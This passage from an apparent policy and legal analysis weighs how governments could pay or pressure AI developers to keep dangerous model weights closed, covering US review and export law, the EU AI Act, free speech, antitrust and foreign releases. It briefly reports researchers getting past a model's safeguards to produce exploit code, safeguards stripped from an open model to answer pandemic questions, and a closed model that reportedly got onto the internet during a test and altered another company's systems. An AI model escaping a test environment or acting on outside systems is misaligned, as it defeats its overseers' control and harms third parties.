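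Taking part in the review has drawbacks besides the time it takes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that participants will face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models, and warns that sensitive details collected in federal systems could attract attackers. It also warns that the review will miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join.

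### Open models stay outside the review

Officials presented the finished framework to AI companies on August 4 but did not publish it. It calls for testing only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while SpaceX and Meta might not. People familiar with the plan told Ramkumar that developers and officials could disagree about what counts as state of the art. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models the next morning.

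MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a lobbying campaign by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association, against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but thinks the campaign "overshot its mark" because he sees no reason to excuse open models from safety checks. Mitchell notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had met President Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the framework meeting.

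The exemption appears to stand, although officials said in August that they might extend the review to open models. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition asked the president on September 9 to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described the coalition as left-right and noted that officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that month. In mid-October, Conner listed the question of which models the framework covers as still open.

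If A builds a model with strong cyber abilities, it faces a review for selling access to the model but apparently none for posting the weights. Federal policy therefore favors releasing the weights, which makes it harder for an official to persuade A to keep them closed.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company then shut off both models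 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the discovery, but if its tests are right, the government withdrew a hosted model over an ability that people could already get elsewhere.

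On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter. Anthropic said the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of work with Anthropic had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests.

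On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also announced that it would give the government earlier access to important new models, tell it quickly about serious ways around the safeguards, supply computing power for joint research and help write a common testing standard. Some of this continued older work. Anthropic didn't describe any of it as a condition of getting its models back, though a government that can stop a firm's sales is in a strong position to ask for promises. None of the commitments concerned publishing weights.

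OpenAI felt the effect within two weeks. On June 26 it released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, and said that the government had asked it to. Officials cleared a wider launch on July 8. Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events turned a voluntary program into licensing, though he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. His think tank opposes the administration, but OpenAI's own announcement supports his main point, and executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky. Developers of the strongest closed models would therefore find it hard to refuse the review, even though the law doesn't require it.

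### Why export law could stop a service but not a download

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment that a new regulation usually requires, as Lawfare explains. The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security called this one unprecedentedly broad because it covered foreigners everywhere.

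It also stretched the meaning of an export. Export rules generally cover items sent abroad or revealed to a foreigner. When a customer in France uses Fable 5, the weights stay on servers Anthropic has chosen and only an answer crosses the border. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm adds that a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't already have that power.

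The department could reply that a model's answers let a rival copy it by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because of how the rules treat ordinary software. A company may need a license to show its source code to a foreigner in the United States. Sharing the compiled program that a computer runs does not trigger that requirement, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source from it. Distilling a model from its answers looks much like that kind of reconstruction.

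One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later, leaving the legal question unsettled. The letter had still worked, because only Anthropic could cut off access and it chose to obey.

Both the law and the practical difficulty favor a developer that publishes its weights. Giving weights privately to a foreigner would probably count as an export, because the weights are the technology itself. But under the rule in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software and technology fall outside export control once they are available to the public without restrictions, and posting them on an open website is enough.

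The Biden administration followed the same principle in January 2025, when it put model weights on the control list. Developers would have needed licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes that the rule left out open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that open-weight models were left out because nobody can contain weights after publication. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

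The Commerce Department still controls some files after publication, including certain encryption software and files that would let a machine make the frame of a gun. It could add the weights of models that fail a danger test, although a court might see that as a restriction on speech. The control would have to apply before the weights are first posted. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that after that point, export controls help only at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy suggests that an American ban could work at sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, and at the cloud companies that run them. That would keep a banned model away from most businesses, but not from a criminal who had a copy and enough hardware.

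Firm A will notice that a letter can end its sales overnight while its model is closed, but can't do much once it has published the weights.

### Where Europe's exemption ends

The European Union also regulates open models more lightly, except for the most powerful ones. The AI Act requires the developer of any general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source license, and publishes the weights with information about the model's design and use, is exempt only from the technical documentation requirement.

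The exemption also depends on the model's license. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, a model doesn't qualify if its license forbids commercial use or requires large users to get separate permission. Meta's Muse Spark Open may therefore fall outside the exemption because its license limits commercial use, even though anyone can download the model.

The documentation exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Frontier models are well above that threshold. Their developers must evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering, whether or not they publish the weights. A European official who wanted to offer regulatory relief in exchange for a promise not to release weights would, unlike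 an American one, not have to overcome an exemption that favored publication. But the act does not reward developers for keeping weights closed.

European law also lets developers show that they meet their duties by following an approved code of practice. Once official standards exist, developers that follow them will be legally presumed to comply. An American law could similarly accept one outside test, together with a promise to keep the weights closed, as proof that a firm had met several duties.

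### Proposals in Congress

Any new federal duty would change the value of regulatory relief. The Congressional Research Service mentions a 2025 bill, H.R. 6356, that would require developers to evaluate certain models before release, and a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that deals with disclosure and security testing. The Center for American Progress describes two newer bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to govern frontier models, but doesn't explain how either would treat published weights. The Center wants Congress to let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, subject to court review, and would apply the same protections to restrictions on open-weight models.

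A power to shut down dangerous models is much more useful against hosted models than against those whose weights have been published. If Congress created only that power, staying closed would become riskier for developers, which would give them another reason to publish. To treat open and closed models alike, the law would also need to require a check before release.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A court could still act in time against a hosted model after launch, but for an open model the government would have to learn of the danger, gather evidence and get a ruling before the developer posted the weights.

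*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, proposed duties that would mostly apply before a model's release, so a developer couldn't avoid them by planning to release it openly. Laboratories would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training, and laboratories would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei had already said in July that testing should cover both open and closed models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture." If it became law, relief from its duties would be worth much more to developers, but offering it in exchange for closed weights would be more dangerous.

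### One federal rule instead of many

Developers have long asked the federal government to override state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Congress can override state laws, which a president can't do by executive order. Anthropic's draft would override some of them, although the company conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

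A federal override of state AI laws normally helps open and closed developers equally, so it gives a firm no reason to choose one approach over the other. Congress could limit the override to firms that keep their most dangerous models closed, and leave the rest under state law. That would reward closure, but only slightly while the main state laws are similar, because a firm can reuse most of its California safety plan in New York. The override would be worth more if several states passed conflicting rules, or if one required approval before release.

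### What a faster launch would be worth to firm A

Suppose that A's closed model would earn $4 million in profit for each day on the market, and that the federal review delays its launch by 30 days. Both figures are invented. If the government waived the review in return for a non-release promise, the relief would be worth

B = 30 × $4 million = $120 million.

That is a fifth of the $600 million that firm A gives up by staying closed, and two-fifths of firm B's $300 million. It is more than firm A would get from the procurement preference, the liability cap, the cheap chips or the security help in the earlier examples. Firm C would take the faster launch and keep its weights closed, which it had always intended to do.

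The government could also move A toward closure by reviewing open models. Suppose the $600 million already reflects the present rules, which delay only closed models, and that a month's delay would cost A as much with an open launch as with a closed one.

| Policy | What A gives up by staying closed |
|---|---|
| Review closed models only | $600 million |
| Review neither | $480 million |
| Review both | $480 million |
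| Review open models only | $360 million |

Reviewing both kinds of model does as much to keep A closed as reviewing neither, without removing any safeguard. It also leaves C's burden unchanged, so the government doesn't reward a firm that needed no persuading. But the review is voluntary, so a firm that wanted to publish could decline it unless Congress made it compulsory or the firm feared some other penalty.

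Reviewing only open models would give firms the strongest incentive to keep weights closed, but leaving closed models unreviewed would be perverse. A government can always make relief more valuable by adding burdens first. A firm that promises to stay closed to escape a burden created for that purpose is avoiding a tax, even if the government calls the arrangement relief.

The $120 million estimate could easily be too high. If A spends the same 30 days on its own tests, the review delays nothing and the waiver is worthless. If the $4 million a day is revenue and A keeps 30 percent of it as profit, the waiver is worth $36 million. And if A already sells an older model, its customers will keep paying for it during the review, so A loses only the extra profit from the new model.

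The figure could also be too low, because A may launch several covered models in two years. Five launches, each 30 days sooner and worth the full $4 million a day, would save $600 million, which is A's whole price. More realistically, the later models would replace A's earlier ones, so each would add less. If each of the last four added $1 million a day, the five waivers would be worth $240 million in total.

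A might want protection against another surprise like the June directive. Anthropic's general model was unavailable for about 18 days, and a shutdown that long would cost A $72 million at its rate. If A saw a one-in-ten chance of such a shutdown during the two years, complete protection would be worth $7.2 million, plus whatever A would pay to avoid losing its customers' trust. No government should offer complete protection, because it may one day have good reason to stop A's model. It could instead promise to show A the evidence and rule quickly on a fix, which would also address Anthropic's complaint that the June letter gave no specific details.

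As with construction permits, the government can't take back time that A has already gained. The waivers would therefore need a clawback, and the contract would have to set a dollar value for each day saved.

### Whether relief removes the wrong safeguards

A non-release promise makes most sense for models with dangerous abilities, which are the models the federal review is meant to catch. Waiving the review would give the least scrutiny to the firms with the most capable systems. Closed weights wouldn't make up for the lost scrutiny, as the Hugging Face breach showed. MacCarthy describes a similar case in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, then a closed model, got onto the internet during a test and altered another company's systems.

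The best approach is to waive only duties that duplicate others. Before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic had the model's safeguards tested by the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organizations and its own staff. A firm in that position may have to describe much the same tests again for California, the European Union and its federal customers. Regulators could accept one report for all three. If a qualified outside tester had already run the NSA's tests on the finished model, the government could also shorten its own review.

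But a second test can find flaws that the first missed, because different people try different attacks. Anthropic says its testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards and found no method that broke them broadly. Amazon's researchers still found a narrow way through. Anthropic considers the flaw minor, yet it trained a new filter in response. An official should therefore readily waive a repeated report but hesitate to waive another round of attack testing. A waiver should also lapse if A changes the model substantially, because the old results may no longer apply.

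MacCarthy answers a related argument, that testing open models is pointless because anyone can remove their safeguards. He cites a researcher who asked an altered Chinese open model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes defeat a closed model's safeguards too, and that this is no reason to omit safeguards. His reply is incomplete, because safeguards are much easier to remove from a downloaded model, and the developer can't repair that copy. A better reason to test open models is to find out what they can do without safeguards before anyone publishes the weights. By that reasoning, an open release needs more thorough review than a closed one, but the August framework gives it none.

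Limiting relief to duplicate testing makes it safer but also less valuable to the firm. If 10 of the 30 days repeated work that other testers had done, A could launch 10 days sooner and gain $40 million, a fifteenth of what it would want for keeping its weights closed.

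## Legal limits and fairness to competitors

An incentive large enough to persuade a firm to keep its weights closed could still fail in court. If publishing weights is a form of speech, the firm might take the government's money, publish anyway, and argue that the government may not pay it to withhold speech. If the firm and its rivals agree together to keep their weights closed, their customers could sue them for restraining trade. Developers of open models would also complain that the government was paying big companies to shut out competition.

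### Whether publishing weights is speech

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. When a law restricts speech because of what it expresses, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which means the government must have a compelling reason and tailor the law narrowly to it. They apply a milder test, intermediate scrutiny, to a law that regulates conduct and restricts speech only incidentally. They are most suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it is published. American courts appear not to have decided how these rules apply to model weights. The closest cases come from a dispute over encryption software in the 1990s.

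Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department classed the program as a munition and told him he needed an export license. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code, the form of a program that people write and read, much as mathematicians do in equations. The government argued that code also controls a machine, but the majority held that a text doesn't lose constitutional protection because it has a function.

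Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it put more weight on what the code can do. To restrict the code, the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the restriction would reduce it. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but sent the case back without deciding whether it did in Junger's case.

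Neither decision resolves the question for weights. The Bernstein judges expressed no opinion about object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Their court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, which then settled (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts still cite it.

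Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks weights are more like object code than source code, because even a skilled engineer can't understand a model by reading its weights and has to run it or analyze it with other software. He borrows an analogy from another professor, Orin Kerr: handing somebody a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also classifies sharing weights as conduct.

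Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view. He argues that a language model's weights are data, not instructions, and encode a huge collection of human speech that the developer selected and arranged. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a curated compilation of other people's speech as expression, even when algorithms help curate it. Paradis doesn't think it matters that people can't read weights, because they can't read the marks on a compact disc either. He adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC, so the weights carry a point of view.

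The comparison between weights and a compact disc is imperfect because a player reproduces the exact song, while a model produces text that nobody wrote. Paradis acknowledges this difference but finds nothing in current law that makes it decisive. His argument is strongest against a law that favors some opinions over others. A rule that applies when a model can help someone make a pathogen has little to do with the developer's opinions, so a court could accept that weights are speech and still apply the milder test. The appeals court in New York took a similar approach in 2001, when it upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs.

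Rozenshtein allows for some exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest regulation. He and two co-authors concede in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026) calls the question unclear but recommends that any system for licensing weights include First Amendment protections.

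An official can easily follow that advice. The promise should cover only weights, leaving A free to publish research papers, source code and its opinions on AI policy, all of which courts have protected. The Ninth Circuit also listed the safeguards a licensing system needs: a short, fixed time for decisions, quick court review and, possibly, a duty on the government to go to court and prove its case. The contract could set a deadline for testing each model and let A appeal promptly to a judge.

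### When the government may pay for silence

A firm that dislikes the conditions on public money can decline the money, so it normally has no legal objection to them. But the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions sometimes bars the government from offering a benefit in return for giving up a constitutional right, even if nobody was entitled to the benefit.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a rule that barred projects funded by federal family planning grants from counseling patients about abortion as a method of family planning or referring them for one. The Court upheld the rule because it applied to the funded project and not to the whole organization. A clinic could still advocate abortion through a separate program that it funded with its own money.

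The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013). Congress had offered billions of dollars to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, but only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups wanted to stay neutral, partly because they worked with prostitutes. The Court struck down the condition by a vote of six to two, reasoning that a group can't profess a belief while it spends public money and disown it the rest of the time. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may specify which activities it wants to fund but may not use the money to control speech outside the program. He admitted that the line is "hardly clear," because Congress can define a program to include almost any condition.

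Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought that the government could prefer partners who shared a program's goals and that nobody had forced the groups to take the money. He also pointed out that a grant frees up an organization's other funds, which it can then spend undermining the program.

Suppose A uses the 50 million hours of public computing time to train one model and promises to keep its weights closed. The promise resembles the rule in *Rust* because it restricts only what the public helped to build, and A may still publish any model it trains on its own chips. A court might object if the public share were tiny. In 1984 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on editorials by public broadcasters because a station that got only 1 percent of its income from federal grants could not air an editorial even with its own money. A should therefore be able to keep public chips out of any model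 it wants to publish. But that freedom also makes the promise weak, since A could train an equally dangerous model on its own chips and post it online.

A promise about all of A's models would protect the public better but is harder to defend, because it restricts models that A built with its own money. The government would answer that it was paying for restraint itself, so the promise defined the program. Scalia's reasoning supports that answer, but the majority refused to let Congress relabel every condition as part of a program's definition. The government could also say that A doesn't have to profess any belief and can keep lobbying for open models, but the broadcasters won even though they didn't have to profess anything either.

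Courts enforce some promises of silence made to the government. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court held a former CIA officer to his agreement to submit his writings for review, and the government took his profits from a book he had published without that review. But in *Overbey v. Baltimore* (2019), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a promise of silence that a woman had made when she settled a police abuse claim for $63,000. The city had withheld half the money because she discussed the case online, and the court found that the public's interest in hearing her outweighed the city's reasons for silencing her. The government's clawback against A would more closely resemble the one in *Snepp* if it protected the public from a demonstrated danger, and Baltimore's if it punished A for publishing a harmless model.

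| What A promises to keep closed | What A gets in return | If weights are speech |
|---|---|---|
| The model it trains on public chips | The chips | Probably valid |
| Every model that fails a danger test | Payment for the delay itself | Uncertain |
| Every model it builds | A contract to screen an agency's email | Probably invalid |

If weights are not speech, the First Amendment is unlikely to prevent any of these bargains, but the agency would still need legal authority to make them.

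A firm's consent also has to be voluntary. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). A firm that promised to keep its weights closed after such a threat could later argue it had no real choice.

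### When rivals promise together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as those that fix prices or divide a market. They judge most others by the "rule of reason," weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. According to a Lawfare analysis of proposals for AI laboratories to pause their work, a laboratory that pauses on its own raises little concern because Section 1 requires an agreement. The same should hold for a firm that decides alone to keep its weights closed.

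If A and B agree with each other not to publish, their customers lose two free models and may have to pay C instead. The firms would say they had acted for safety, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from engineers, who claimed that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the rule of reason considers only effects on competition. Showing that officials had encouraged the agreement would not be enough either. In 1940 the Court refused to excuse oil companies for fixing prices merely because federal officials had known of the scheme and tolerated it.

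The safest course is a separate contract with each firm. Firm A will want to know whether firm B is signing, since B could take A's customers by releasing its weights while A's stay closed. But if the official carries each firm's terms to the other, or makes A's promise depend on B's, a court could infer that the two firms had agreed through a go-between. The release clause described earlier avoids much of this risk because it depends on what others publish, not on what a rival promises.

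The source of the money also matters. *FTC v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013), a U.S. Supreme Court case, involved Solvay, a drug company with a patent on a testosterone gel. Solvay sued companies that wanted to sell generic versions. In the settlement, they agreed to stay out of the market for several years, and Solvay paid them, even though it had accused them of infringement. It reportedly paid Actavis alone $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The Federal Trade Commission argued that the companies were sharing monopoly profits at patients' expense.

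The Court told judges to assess such payments under the rule of reason rather than presume them unlawful. But it warned that a large, unexplained payment can violate antitrust law, because it suggests that the patent holder doubted its patent would hold up and was buying off competition. The companies could have settled without a payment by letting the generic drugs enter before the patent expired.

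*Actavis* doesn't apply directly when a government pays A out of taxes, because the government isn't protecting its own profits. But if open releases by A and B would cost C $250 million in profit over two years, C would be willing to put $200 million into a fund that paid them to stay closed. That arrangement would look much like Solvay's, with the government making the payments. Closed developers should therefore not finance the program, even if they offer to and Congress is short of money.

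### Protection under the Defense Production Act

Officials may sometimes need several firms to meet, for example to agree on a common danger test, but quick advice on what antitrust law allows will be hard to get. Just Security notes that the enforcement agencies have withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and that their formal opinions on particular plans often take months.

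Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers firms a defense against antitrust claims if they make an agreement at the government's request. It works roughly as follows:

1. The president, or an official acting for the president, finds that conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs," in the words of the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*.
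2. The official publishes rules for developing agreements, consults the industry and approves the making of one.
3. The attorney general has to find that no less anticompetitive agreement, and no course without an agreement, could reasonably achieve the purpose.
4. Once the agreement takes effect, firms can use the defense for actions they take to develop it or carry it out. The government monitors them, and the agreement lapses after five years unless officials renew it.

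The Trump administration has recently used section 708 for nuclear fuel. A 2025 executive order told the Energy Department to seek voluntary agreements with American nuclear companies, and a Federal Register notice describes a plan for a consortium. The Energy Department's procedures are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025). The Justice Department has approved the consortium, which covers work from mining uranium to reprocessing used fuel. The Justice Department calls the protection a "limited antitrust defense" and says it will keep monitoring the members.

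An agreement to withhold weights fits section 708 less well than the nuclear companies' agreement does. The section's title refers to "expansion of production capacity and supply," and the nuclear companies are working together to produce more fuel, while a non-release agreement would reduce supply. The title also mentions "preparedness programs," and officials could argue that a delay gives hospitals and power companies time to fix their software before attackers can download a stronger model. That argument would be more convincing if the agreement included the repairs and gave defenders early access. The attorney general would also have to explain why separate promises from each firm would not be enough, which may be difficult because separate promises are simpler. Section 708 therefore seems better suited to shared tests and threat reports than to an agreement to withhold weights.

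### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes public rules to serve its own interests. According to Axios, David Sacks and other critics apply the term to scrutiny of open-weight models, which they say could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release anything. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Anthropic, saying in its headline that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good." Some critics have no rival product to sell, such as Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House on technology. He told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a big problem for research.

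The closed developers have replies to the charge that they support regulation only to burden open rivals. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the two companies oppose such bans. The closed developers also don't always want the same rules. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts safety bill that required independent tests every six months, public reports of the results and penalties that the state could seek in court, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. A company that wanted only to burden its open rivals would be unlikely to ask for regular tests of its own models. But a costly rule can still favor a rich company, which can afford tests that would strain a startup.

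Paying firms to keep weights closed differs from the regulation that Sacks criticizes, since a firm that refuses the money may still publish its weights. But it also creates an opportunity for regulatory capture. C would save $250 million if A and B stayed closed, even if it received no payment itself, so it has a reason to lobby for the program and to exaggerate the danger of open weights. If it also collected the uniform payment of $600 million, it could use the money to undercut smaller rivals. The open letter that Nvidia hosts defends open models partly as a source of competition, some of which the program would pay to remove.

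Three choices in the program's design would answer much of the complaint:

- **Open eligibility.** Any developer whose model reaches the danger threshold should be able to apply, including a startup or a firm with no friends in Washington. The government should pay for the tests, so that their cost doesn't keep small firms out.
- **Published terms.** The threshold, the rules for calculating payments and each signed contract should be public, apart from details that would help an attacker. Competitors could then check whether a favored firm had received a better deal. The White House did the opposite when it kept its review framework secret.
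- **Expiry dates.** Each promise should end after a fixed term, and so should the program unless Congress votes to renew it. A program that protects an industry from competition soon acquires defenders, and they should have to produce new evidence of danger.

Open eligibility conflicts with the earlier advice to pay only firms that would otherwise publish. The official can resolve this by letting every firm apply under the same rule, with payment only for losses it can support with documents that predate the program. C would qualify for recognition and perhaps a small sum. The government can also keep its price ceiling secret during negotiations, as long as it publishes the ceiling afterward.

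A startup that planned to build on A's weights, or a cloud company that planned to host them, would lose business without being a party to the deal. Hosted fine-tuning at a fair price would make up for some of the startup's loss. The cloud company would get nothing unless A let it host the closed model.

### Forcing closure and paying for it

A government could avoid the bargaining by ordering firms to keep dangerous weights closed and compensating them. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government do this with inventions. The patent office shows defense agencies the applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who violates an order can lose the patent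 rights and go to prison for up to two years. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

The inventor can ask the agency to pay for the harm the order causes and, if the two can't agree, sue for more. The inventor has to prove the loss, which is hard when the sales never took place, and A would face the same problem.

That burden of proof would ease the government's main difficulty in buying promises. If A and B could prove their full losses, the government would pay $900 million, half the cost of the uniform offer, and C would get nothing because it never meant to publish. If A and B could each prove only half, the government would pay $450 million and the firms would bear the other $450 million. An order would also bind a firm that refused every offer. But firms would still exaggerate their losses in court, and a developer that feared an order might publish early or train its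 next model abroad.

The 1951 act would not cover most weights, because it works through patent applications and developers don't need a patent to publish a model. Congress would have to write a new law, and if weights are speech, an order against publishing them would be a prior restraint. The Ninth Circuit noted that the government can justify such an order on national security grounds only by proving that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage." A test showing that a model might help some future criminal would probably not meet that standard. In 1979 a judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

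A voluntary promise is therefore easier to defend legally than compulsion while the evidence of danger is uncertain. Compulsion makes more sense if tests show a grave and immediate danger and a developer refuses to wait.

### State aid in Europe

State aid law would be another obstacle for EU governments. It generally forbids them to give selected companies an advantage that distorts competition and affects trade between member states, unless the European Commission approves it or an exemption applies. Cash, discounted computing time and tax relief can all count as state aid. If France wanted to pay a developer €500 million to keep its weights closed, it would normally have to notify the Commission and wait for approval. France could argue that it was buying a service at the market price, but there is no market for withholding models against which to check that price. State aid rules generally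 don't cover support that EU bodies provide from the EU's own budget.

If France paid a developer without the approval it needed, the Commission could order France to recover the money with interest, even if the developer had kept its weights closed. The developer should therefore insist on seeing the Commission's approval before it cancels a release.

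## Whether a domestic bargain works when firms abroad still release

Even a contract that survives every legal challenge in the United States binds only the firms that sign it. Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have no such obligation to the American government, and the delay the contract pays for ends once one of them releases the weights of an equally dangerous model.

### One release anywhere is enough

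Economists call this a weakest-link problem. If several landowners each build part of a sea wall around an island, the lowest part determines how well the whole island stays dry. Suppose that several developers will each publish a model with some dangerous ability, on dates t₁, t₂ and so on. The public gets that ability on

T = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ).

Paying a developer to wait changes T only if that developer would have published first, and then only until the next one publishes.

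Amazon's release of Ergo shows that a promise to withhold a model can achieve little when a similar one is already public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open and closed models on a general index of AI ability. Ergo, whose weights Amazon published on December 1, scored 323. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, available to download since November 4, scored 337. By that measure, paying Amazon to withhold Ergo would not have delayed public access to a model that capable. A test of dangerous abilities might rank the two models differently.

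Even after a foreign release, keeping Firm A's weights closed may offer some protection, because its model might be better at some dangerous task or run on cheaper machines. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Withholding a small model with the same skills would still keep those skills from criminals who can't afford that hardware.

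Some observers think the time left is too short to matter. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June, Uren (2026) agreed with a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He understood the agencies to believe that governments could no longer keep AI's offensive cyber abilities from malicious users. But "moot" is too strong if open models still trail closed ones by several months, as every recent measurement has found.

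### How far open models trail closed ones

The most detailed comparison of dangerous skills in open and closed models is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks, including one that required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to 10 months.

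Other researchers measured different abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives separate estimates for general ability and cyber skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks models can complete. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3.

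| Source | Date in 2026 | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | about 4.4 months |
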